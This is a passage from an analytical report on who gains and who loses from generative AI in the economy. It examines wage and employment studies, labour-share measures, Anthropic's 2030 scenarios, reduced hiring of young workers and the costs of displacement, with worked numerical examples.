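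The Danish and American results don't necessarily conflict. If AI lowered pay throughout an occupation, users and non-users could lose equally, and comparing them would show no difference. But there was no sign of such a fall in Denmark by the end of 2024.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports an even larger estimate, linking each additional standard deviation of exposure to wages about 17.5 percent lower in 2023. The estimate for 2024 was about 10 percent and could have been due to chance. Allowing for other economic shocks in the same period barely changed the result. Still, a 17.5 percent fall within a year is very hard to reconcile with tools that saved Danish users 3 percent of their time a year later.

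The evidence on young Americans is too imprecise to show whether their relative pay rose or fell in industries exposed to generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures the earnings gap between young new hires in exposed industries and those in other industries, then subtracts the same gap for older workers. The young hires' relative earnings fell by about 2.7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. The mix of people hired may also have changed, so the result doesn't show how any particular worker's pay changed.

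Another American estimate, from ProMarket, is more favourable to workers, with about 29 percent of AI-linked output gains reaching labour. But labour as a whole can gain because firms hire more people, even if nobody gets a raise. Johnston and Makridis, in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records from nearly all American employers and found that output rose by 7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI assistants can't explain its start.

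### More work for the same pay

Employers can also take back saved time by asking for more work. In a summer 2026 survey, Lazer and colleagues asked American workers whether their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent said yes, compared with 25 percent where only a few people did.

This doesn't prove that AI raised the demands, because an ambitious manager may both push staff to use AI and set higher targets. The answers also don't show how much extra work employers expect. Three extra hours would leave a worker who saves five hours better off, but one who saves only an hour worse off.

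Payroll records don't show the difference between these two workers if their pay stays the same. The economist Aaron Terrazas, quoted in Quartz (2026), describes how companies reduce compensation without changing base salaries, by cutting benefits, lowering bonuses or adding responsibilities for the same pay. Records of total earnings would include a lower bonus, but they would omit the extra responsibilities and probably many of the lost benefits.

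Higher targets can lengthen the working week. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports in a 40-hour week, and AI cuts the time per report from four hours to three. She can now finish ten reports in 30 hours, but if her manager raises the target to 15, she needs 45. Her output per hour has then risen by a third, but on a fixed salary her pay per hour has fallen by 11 percent.

There is little direct evidence on whether workers who use AI end up working longer hours. *The Unproven Promise of AI*, a report by the jobs platform ZipRecruiter, finds that workers say they are working harder, but they may not be working longer, and the finding doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The Danish study found no change in recorded hours, but payroll systems often record paid hours, so they can miss work that salaried employees do at home in the evening. Time diaries from the same people before and after they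 start using AI would be a better test.

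## Tracing the share that goes to owners

Flat pay alone doesn't show that firms' owners are keeping the gain from AI. An analyst also has to measure what owners receive and then work out which households get the money.

### Four ways to measure owners' gains

Company profits are the most direct measure of the owners' share. A researcher can compare the profits of firms that adopt AI with those of similar firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for workers' pay. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so the comparison has to start before adoption. The comparison can also exaggerate what owners gain as a group. If a travel agency uses AI to take $10,000 of profit from a rival, the rival's owner loses what the agency's owner gains.

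The *labour share*, the part of income that goes to workers, avoids this problem when an analyst measures it for a whole region or country. It is

labour share = employees' pay ÷ value added,

where value added is sales minus the cost of goods and services bought from other firms. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent.

A falling labour share doesn't always mean that workers are poorer. Suppose a firm has $1 million of value added and pays its staff $600,000. AI raises value added to $1.1 million and pay to $630,000. The labour share falls from 60 to about 57 percent, although the staff earn $30,000 more. Tabarrok (2026) makes the same point about whole economies in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. Workers' total income falls only if the drop in their share outweighs the growth of the economy.

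Share prices respond much faster than profits or the labour share, but they reflect the profits investors expect rather than current profits. In an early study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang examined the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues, firms whose workforces were more exposed to AI gained about 5 percent in value.

A 5 percent rise in a company's value can reflect very different expectations. Suppose investors discount future profits at 8 percent a year and had expected the company's profits to stay flat. They might now expect profits to be 5 percent higher from next year on, or they might expect no change for ten years and then profits that are permanently 11 percent higher. Investors may also be wrong. The 2022 result is now useful mostly as a record of what they thought of the first ChatGPT.

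When a share price rises because investors expect higher profits, the gain goes to whoever holds the shares at the time, so the date of the rise affects who benefits. Someone who buys the shares a month later pays a price that already includes the expected profits, and earns only an ordinary return if those profits arrive. An analyst who adds the price rise to the later profits counts the same gain twice.

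AI companies' revenue is the weakest of the four measures. It shows how much customers spend on AI, but a company with billions in revenue can still lose money. Adding up revenue along the supply chain also counts the same dollars more than once. If a law firm pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays $60 of that to a data centre, and the data centre pays $30 to a chipmaker, the three suppliers report $190 in revenue from the law firm's $100.

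Competition largely determines how much of this revenue becomes profit. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described two possibilities without predicting either. AI could become a cheap commodity, which would spread the gains widely, or advantages in data and computing power could let a few companies dominate, and the returns would go mainly to their owners.

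### Older AI and the labour share in Europe

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, studied 273 regions from 2000 to 2017. They measured each region's AI innovation by the number of AI patents per worker that its companies and inventors had applied for at the European Patent Office. They tested whether a region's labour share fell as its stock of AI patents grew, after allowing for changes that affected all regions in the same year. Their main estimates also allow for investment in equipment, research spending and output per worker.

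They report that each doubling of AI innovation lowered the labour share by 0.5 to 1.6 percent. The average labour share was about 52 percent, so a fall of 1.6 percent is about 0.8 percentage points. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, a summary for general readers by Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, instead gives the range as 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, which makes the effect look almost twice as large.

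Even the range in the paper seems too high. It matches the paper's elasticities, which run from about −0.005 to −0.016, multiplied by 100. That shortcut works for small changes but not for a doubling. The exact calculation for the upper end is

1 − 2^(−0.016) ≈ 1.1 percent,

and the lower end becomes about 0.35 percent. In percentage points, a doubling would lower the labour share by roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Minniti and colleagues put the fall that AI may actually have caused at only 0.09 to 0.31 points.

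Patents in other fields, including older information technology, were associated with a higher labour share, which makes it less likely that the AI result just reflects a general feature of inventive regions. But most regions had very few AI patents. The median was 0.7 per million workers, so a "doubling" could mean one more patent. The estimate also shrank by more than half, from −0.011 to −0.005, when the researchers divided patents and the other measures by the region's output instead of its number of workers.

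Company accounting could also explain the fall in the labour share. The patent data assign each patent to the applicant's region, which may be where a company has its head office. If the company books its licence income there, local profits rise and the labour share falls, even if AI hasn't replaced anyone's work.

The study provides little direct evidence about AI assistants, because its data don't cover generative AI and patents show where people invent a technology rather than where firms use it. It is most useful as a precedent, since an earlier kind of AI seems to have moved a small part of income from workers to owners.

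Among workers, those with medium and high levels of education lost the most, mainly through lower pay. In a follow-up paper, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI innovation lowered the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7 percent. AI could therefore narrow the gap between workers while widening the gap between workers and owners.

### What executives report and what workers expect

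In a more recent survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

If productivity hasn't changed, AI has probably produced little gain for owners to keep. The sample is better than most, since the American and British teams recruited executives by telephone and didn't pay them. The executives' past forecasts of sales and employment had fairly closely matched what later happened at their firms.

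But the survey defined productivity as sales volume per employee, which misses some gains to owners. A design firm that uses AI to replace a freelance illustrator can make more profit with the same sales and the same staff. Executives may also overlook small effects. They used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and a quarter didn't use it at all. If employees save 3 percent of their time, as Danish workers reported, executives could easily miss the effect on sales among everything else that changes in three years.

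For the next three years, the same executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. These forecasts don't determine how much owners will gain, because that also depends on pay. Suppose a firm's value added is $100, of which workers get $60, and that value added grows in line with output:

- If pay per worker stays the same, the wage bill falls to $59.58 and owners' income rises from $40 to $41.22, or by about 3 percent. The labour share falls to 59.1 percent.
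- If pay per worker rises by 1.5 percent, the labour share stays at 60 percent, and workers and owners both gain 0.8 percent.

Workers are much more certain about who will benefit. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, 51 percent said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Six percent said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven said that nobody would benefit. The poll has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points.

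These answers are compatible with the executives' reports, because the poll asked about the effects of widespread use and the executives were describing the past. They aren't evidence that owners have gained. The poll also groups people differently from the way the labour share does. Executives are employees, so their salaries and bonuses count as labour income. If AI doubled every chief executive's bonus at the expense of profits, many workers would feel the poll's majority had been right, but the labour share would rise.

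### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could divide American income between workers and owners by the start of 2030. The projections come from Anthropic's own economists, who attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| Compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
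|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Capital's part of the extra income | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The modest scenario shows why an analyst shouldn't judge the split by the labour share alone. Of every $100 of income without AI, workers get $60 and owners $40. With AI, workers gain 0.6 percent of $60, or $0.36, and owners gain 3.1 percent of $40, or $1.24. The labour share barely moves, yet owners receive more than three quarters of the new income.

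In the extreme scenario the labour share falls by a quarter and GDP rises by a third, so workers' total income is almost what it would have been without AI. Workers in office and professional jobs lose a lot of income, while those in other jobs gain a lot.

Capital income also overstates what owners gain. In the extreme scenario it rises by 81 percent, but the economy also has 56 percent more capital, such as buildings, machines and computers. If each unit of capital earned only what it would have without AI, capital income would still rise by 56 percent. Someone has to save or borrow to pay for the extra capital, and an incidence analyst should subtract that cost.

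The split between workers and owners depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. If firms can easily build more data centres and machines, owners compete with one another, returns stay low and more of the gain goes into wages. If they can't, owners of existing capital can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues varied only this assumption in the extreme scenario. Average wages in 2030 ranged from 9 percent below to 30 percent above their level without AI, and the labour share ranged from 41 to 49 percent.

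Workers as a whole can also lose. In one variation, AI replaces a lot of work but is only moderately more productive than the people it replaces, no new tasks appear for workers, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Owners receive about 160 percent of the GDP gain, because they get all the new income and part of what workers would have earned without AI.

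The model leaves out the dominant AI companies that Barr described. It assumes competitive markets in which prices equal costs, and it treats computing equipment like any other capital. If a few companies could charge well above their costs, owners might receive more than they do in the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

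An analyst comparing these projections with published statistics should follow one measure of the labour share over time rather than compare the levels of two. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reported that the American labour share had fallen to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's model starts from 60 percent in the same year. The two figures almost certainly use different definitions. Official measures differ, for example, in which industries they cover and how they treat the income of self-employed people. The 53 percent figure is therefore not good evidence that the country has passed Anthropic's substantial scenario four years early.

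A record low also doesn't show that AI is responsible, because the American labour share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT existed. Korinek and colleagues note that the four-point fall in their substantial scenario would be slightly smaller than the entire decline over the four decades after 1980.

### From companies to households

Once an analyst has an estimate of the extra profit, the next task is to find the people who own it. This takes four steps:

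1. Subtract corporation tax, which goes to the government.
2. Subtract the part that belongs to foreign shareholders. If the analysis covers everything the country's households gain from AI, add what they earn from foreign companies.
3. Assign the part held by pension funds. In a retirement account whose value follows the market, the saver gains. If an employer has promised a fixed pension, the retired worker's payments stay the same, and the gain mostly goes to the employer, who can contribute less to the fund. For a public pension, that means taxpayers.
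4. Divide the remainder among households according to what they own.

Profits that a company keeps instead of paying out as dividends belong in the total too, since they make its shares more valuable.

For the last step, Barr gives the distribution of American household wealth. The bottom half of households hold less than 3 percent of it, the top tenth hold 59 percent, and the top thousandth hold 15 percent. The Federal Reserve data behind these figures include pension savings, so adding pensions separately would count them twice.

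Suppose AI produces a gain of $100, which could be split into $70 for pay and $30 for profit, or $20 for pay and $80 for profit. The shares of extra pay in the table are assumptions, while the shares of profit follow Barr's figures, with the bottom half's share rounded up to 3 percent.

| Households | Share of extra pay | Share of extra profit | Gain if $70 is pay | Gain if $20 is pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
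| Bottom half | 20% | 3% | $14.90 | $6.40 |
| Next 40 percent | 50% | 38% | $46.40 | $40.40 |
| Top tenth | 30% | 59% | $38.70 | $53.20 |

The bottom half of households receives less than half as much under the second split, although the total gain is the same. Each dollar that moves from pay to profit costs these households 17 cents, because they receive 20 percent of pay but only 3 percent of profit.

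The result also depends on whose pay rises. In Fan and Nguyen's American figures, the worst-paid 48 percent of workers account for only about 11 percent of the hours AI saves. If extra pay were distributed in proportion to those hours, the bottom half would get $8.60 under the first split and $4.60 under the second. These households would still benefit if a larger share of the gain went to pay, but by much less.

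Dividing profit by share of total wealth probably overstates how much goes to the bottom half. Wealth includes homes and cars, which don't entitle their owners to a company's earnings, and company shares are usually more concentrated among the rich than other property is. If the bottom half held 1 percent of company shares, it would receive $0.80 of $80 in profit instead of $2.40.

Foreign ownership mainly reduces the gains at the top. If foreigners owned a quarter of the companies, $60 of the $80 in profit would stay with American households. The top tenth's total gain would fall from $53.20 to $41.40, and the bottom half's from $6.40 to $5.80.

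The example also treats the bottom half by wealth and the bottom half by pay as the same households, which they aren't. A newly qualified doctor with student loans may have a high salary and no net wealth, while a retired couple may own shares and have no wages. To add up pay and profit correctly, an analyst needs data that record both for the same household.

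## Estimating who bears job and wage losses

Part of what owners gain from AI may come from people who lose work or pay. Estimating those losses requires knowing how likely AI is to displace people in each income group and how much displacement costs them. The clearest sign of harm so far is a shortage of jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI, but researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

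### The expected-loss calculation

For each income group,

expected loss per person = chance of displacement × loss if displaced.

*Displacement* means losing a job, hours or a chance to be hired because AI does the work. Estimates should count only the displacement that AI adds. If 10 percent of bookkeepers would have lost their jobs over the next five years anyway, and AI raises this to 13 percent, a bookkeeper's chance of displacement by AI is 3 percent. If a displaced bookkeeper loses $50,000 on average, the expected loss is $1,500 per bookkeeper.

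Bookkeepers who keep their jobs may also lose if AI holds down their pay. The fuller formula is

expected loss per person = *p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *W*,

where *p* is the chance of displacement, *L* is the loss if displaced and *W* is the pay that those who stay lose. If *W* is $400 over the five years, the bookkeeper's expected loss rises to $1,888.

The analyst then divides each group's loss by its income before AI. Well-paid people may be more likely to be displaced, while low-paid people may lose a larger share of their income when they are. An analyst who estimates only the chance of displacement can therefore misidentify which group loses most relative to its income.

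### What exposure scores and layoff counts miss

Exposure scores measure which tasks AI could technically do, but they are easily mistaken for the chance of displacement. They leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether a firm uses AI, and any growth in demand as AI makes products cheaper. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from many studies and found that exposure is generally higher in better-paid occupations. Mistaking the scores for a measure of job loss would therefore place most of the burden on the well-off.

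In one study, Anthropic tried to measure job displacement more closely by giving more weight to automated and work-related uses of Claude. *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of that study, reports that workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be older, female, more educated and higher-paid. Unemployment among these workers had not risen systematically since late 2022, although there were signs that employers had slowed their hiring of younger people.

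Slower hiring harms people who don't appear in layoff counts. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and 30 percent of them leave each year for other jobs. It used to hire 30 replacements a year, but with AI it hires 20. It has 90 juniors after one year, 83 after two and eventually about 67, without laying anyone off. The people harmed are those it would otherwise have hired. Many of them will take other jobs, so they may not appear in unemployment figures either.

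Freelancers can also lose work without a layoff, and payroll records don't cover them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent on online freelance platforms.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on missed hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records to follow a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by one of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into fifths.

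They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent,

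up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Using 19 percent as the chance that a young worker in an exposed occupation ended up without work would greatly exaggerate the loss. Of every 100 young employees in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By June 2026 the 57 had become 51 and the other 43 had become 47, so the total fell by only 2. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the other one, it would have reached 63, so 12 jobs seem to be missing. But a graduate who couldn't find work as a programmer and became a care worker lowers the first group and raises the second, so the comparison counts her twice. People who moved to other occupations may still earn less than they would have.

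Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a California study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, so reduced hiring may not account for all the harm.

The losses extend beyond would-be programmers. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, a difference seen among workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's because more young women work in exposed occupations that are shrinking.

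The kind of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by the share of related Claude conversations in which people handed over whole tasks. In occupations where that share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The relationship was much weaker among older workers. This pattern fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' work, but the comparison relies on company records that often match conversations to the wrong occupation.

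### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Several other changes could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, remote work made it harder to train beginners, and school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared.

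The researchers tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The estimates below use firms with records since 2018. They show how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Occupations compared | Gap in percentage points | Range |
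|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Similar amount of remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Similar share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Similar in all three ways | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap in these data, and removing technology firms or computer occupations changes it little. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings instead, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI.

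The most serious challenge to the estimate is that comparing only occupations with similar levels of education halves it. If something other than AI reduced the demand for graduates, the smaller figure is better. But AI may be most able to replace the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks. In that case, this comparison removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

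The decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations seems to be more than a reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. Their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30, to about 17 points below its relative level in 2018 and 2019. The decline also continued after interest rates had started to fall.

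The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 percentage points there, which could have been due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed occupations. Some people whom private firms didn't hire may have found jobs in schools, hospitals or government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference.

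In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Earlier versions of the paper led with those estimates. The 19 percent figure is simpler but doesn't account for those changes.

Following the same people as they age could help separate the explanations. If the pandemic left one generation poorly prepared, its members should still struggle in their late twenties, while the next group of beginners does better. If AI has replaced beginners' tasks, each new group should have the same trouble. If hiring recovers after interest rates fall, that would suggest borrowing costs were the cause.

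### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

A more direct test is whether junior hiring fell most at the firms that adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run this test, because ADP removes the firms' names. They compared states instead. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states that use Claude most, where it dropped by about 19 percent. But those states may also have more technology companies.

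*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, uses American résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved implementing generative AI. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, graduates of middle-ranking universities lost the most.

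The Danish evidence points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs declined in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hadn't reduced their share of early-career workers any more than other workplaces had, and total hours, hiring and departures didn't differ either. The researchers also followed people who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and found no loss of hours.

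The Danish estimate is precise enough to limit how much of the decline AI adoption could explain. It rules out a fall of more than about a third of a percentage point in the early-career share at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. These were about 43 percent of workplaces, so the largest effect consistent with the data is

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

The early-career share fell from around 8 percent by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, so encouraging chatbot use could account for at most about a quarter of the fall.

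AI could also reduce hiring in ways that limit doesn't cover. The calculation assumes no effect at the other 57 percent of workplaces, but about 41 percent of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot had still used chatbots for work. A manager who hasn't adopted AI might also stop hiring because they expect it to improve. And a firm without AI might cut junior jobs because rivals that use it have taken its customers. In all three cases, comparing adopters with other firms would understate AI's effect.

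The American comparison has the opposite weakness. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may already have been moving towards a smaller, more senior workforce. It may also be investing more heavily in AI than a Danish firm that only encourages its employees to use chatbots. The two studies therefore cover different kinds of adoption in different countries, and their results don't strictly contradict each other.

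A better test would combine payroll records, the date and extent of each firm's AI use, and a survey of what managers expected before they adopted AI. It would also need newer data than the Danish records, which predate today's AI agents.

### Anthropic's own hiring

In Anthropic's published account of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report showing that since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of technical staff from 21 to 14 percent.

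A falling share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs, because Anthropic tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, for example from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. If the share had stayed at 21%, there would have been 63, or 21 more. Whether those 21 count as displaced depends on whether Anthropic would have grown as fast without AI.

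In an internal survey from April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. Asking managers is more direct than inferring the cause from employment trends, but they may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

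Anthropic is an unusual employer because it builds the agents and can probably attract experienced applicants more easily than most firms. It also benefits if other companies believe that Claude can do junior work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's report illustrates how a firm can reduce its demand for beginners while it grows, but it isn't a basis for estimating the chance of displacement across the whole workforce.

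### Wage losses for people who still have jobs

Studies of wage losses mostly compare either occupations or individual workers. An occupation-level study compares average pay in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI arrived, much as roll-out studies compare teams with and without a tool.

This design can detect a fall in pay that affects everyone in an occupation, whether or not they use AI. But it assumes that pay growth in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and changes in who works in an occupation can distort average pay. Suppose an occupation has 50 juniors who earn $40,000 and 50 seniors who earn $80,000, so average pay is $60,000. If employers stop filling ten of the junior jobs, average pay rises to about $62,200. The study would show a pay increase of nearly 4 percent, even though nobody got a raise.

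The investment firm Apollo used this design for its estimate of slower wage growth in exposed American occupations. Its largest figure is a 24.3 percent decline for service workers. A relative fall that large in about two years would be extraordinary, and the data include so few highly exposed occupations that one or two unusual ones could produce it. Apollo calls its estimate of total losses a conservative lower bound because Claude records understate how widely people use AI. But matching conversations to the wrong occupations could make the estimate too high or too low.

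Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed occupations. To check whether changes in the workforce were hiding a loss, they looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and new hires. Pay for people who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older hires grew slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were small compared with the gap in employment. The payroll data don't entirely rule out Apollo's result for service workers, because base pay excludes tips, bonuses and overtime.

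A worker-level study follows the same people over time, so changes in who works in an occupation don't distort its results. One example is the Danish study of chatbot users' earnings, which found no effect. But such a study can miss a fall in pay that users and non-users share, and it doesn't measure losses to people who were never hired. An analyst therefore needs both worker-level and occupation-level studies, plus a separate estimate of missed hiring.

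Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that pay can rise when AI takes over the parts of a job that require little expertise, because the remaining work needs specialists. If AI takes over the expert parts instead, more people can do the job and pay can fall. For example, an accounting office that uses AI for data entry may employ fewer people but pay them more on average. The occupation's average wage can then rise even though data-entry clerks have lost their jobs.

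### What displacement costs

There isn't yet a long record of what happens to people displaced by AI, so the best guide is research on earlier job losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the 1980s. Many of these workers found new jobs that paid less, and the group's long-term losses averaged about 25 percent of annual earnings.

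Laid-off workers lose much more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Their lifetime earnings losses, valued at the time of the layoff, averaged 1.4 years of previous earnings when unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For someone who earned $42,000 a year, those losses are about $59,000 and $118,000.

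These figures may be too high for people who had been in their jobs for only a few months. They may be too low for losses caused by AI if it reduces demand for the same skills at every employer. A machinist whose factory closes can look for work at another factory, but a clerk whose work AI can do may find that other offices have also stopped hiring.

People who miss out on being hired need a different estimate, since they have no previous job to lose. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which people who entered the workforce during a recession earned about 10 percent less in their first year, an effect that had mostly faded seven years after graduation. The losses were larger for graduates in low-earning subjects such as philosophy than for those in high-earning ones such as finance. If the loss starts at 10 percent and shrinks evenly to zero in the eighth year, it adds up to 40 percent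 of a year's pay, or $20,000 for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. Losses caused by AI could be larger if the entry-level jobs never return.

Workers also differ in how well they can cope with losing a job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) measured this for American occupations using workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, and how many jobs are nearby. Savings give people time to search for a good job instead of taking the first one available. Older workers usually find it harder to retrain or move.

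Researchers found that most workers in highly exposed occupations were relatively well placed to adapt. But about 6.1 million workers were in occupations that combined high exposure with low capacity to adapt. Most of them did clerical or administrative work, and about 86 percent were women.

Manning and Aguirre's index ranks occupations but doesn't estimate dollar losses. It also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although a 28-year-old receptionist in Chicago and a 61-year-old receptionist in a small town have very different prospects. An analyst can use the index to identify which groups are likely to lose more than the average displaced worker, but needs earnings records to estimate how much more.

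### When the group at lower risk loses more

The example below uses hypothetical figures to compare software analysts, who earn $130,000, with office clerks, who earn $42,000. Over five years, AI adds 4 percentage points to an analyst's chance of losing their job and 3 points to a clerk's.

A displaced analyst spends three months out of work and then earns 5 percent less for five years. That costs 0.25 + 5 × 0.05, or half a year's pay. A displaced clerk has less savings and fewer other jobs nearby, spends six months out of work, and then earns 10 percent less for ten years. That costs 0.5 + 10 × 0.10, or one and a half years' pay.

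| | Software analyst | Office clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $130,000 | $42,000 |
| Added chance of displacement | 4% | 3% |
| Loss if displaced | $65,000 | $63,000 |
| Expected loss | $2,600 | $1,890 |
| Expected loss as a share of annual pay | 2.0% | 4.5% |

The analysts face more risk and a larger expected loss in dollars, but the clerks' expected loss is more than twice as large as a share of pay. The clerks would still be worse off by that measure unless their added risk fell below about 1.3 percent, a third of the analysts' added risk.

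The result depends heavily on how long the loss lasts. If displaced clerks recovered as quickly as analysts do, their expected loss would be only 1.5 percent of annual pay, less than the analysts'. A researcher who has good data on layoffs but guesses at later earnings could therefore easily get the ranking wrong.

An expected loss is also an average over a whole group, even when only a few people in it lose anything. In this example, 97 of every 100 clerks lose nothing to AI, while the other three lose $63,000 each. A pay cut that took $1,890 from every clerk over five years would add up to the same total, but it would be much less likely to leave any of them unable to pay the rent.

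## Combining gains and losses by household

The last step is to add up what each household gains and loses, after taxes and benefits. A clerk who loses her job to AI may live with someone who got a raise, own shares that have gone up, or qualify for benefits that replace part of her pay. Separate estimates for clerks and shareholders can't show how these changes combine in one household.

The usual method is *microsimulation*. An analyst starts with a survey that records the members, jobs and incomes of thousands of households. The analyst changes those incomes to fit a scenario, for example by removing some clerks' pay, and then computes each household's new income under the country's tax and benefit rules. The method handles taxes and benefits well, but it can't test whether the scenario is realistic.

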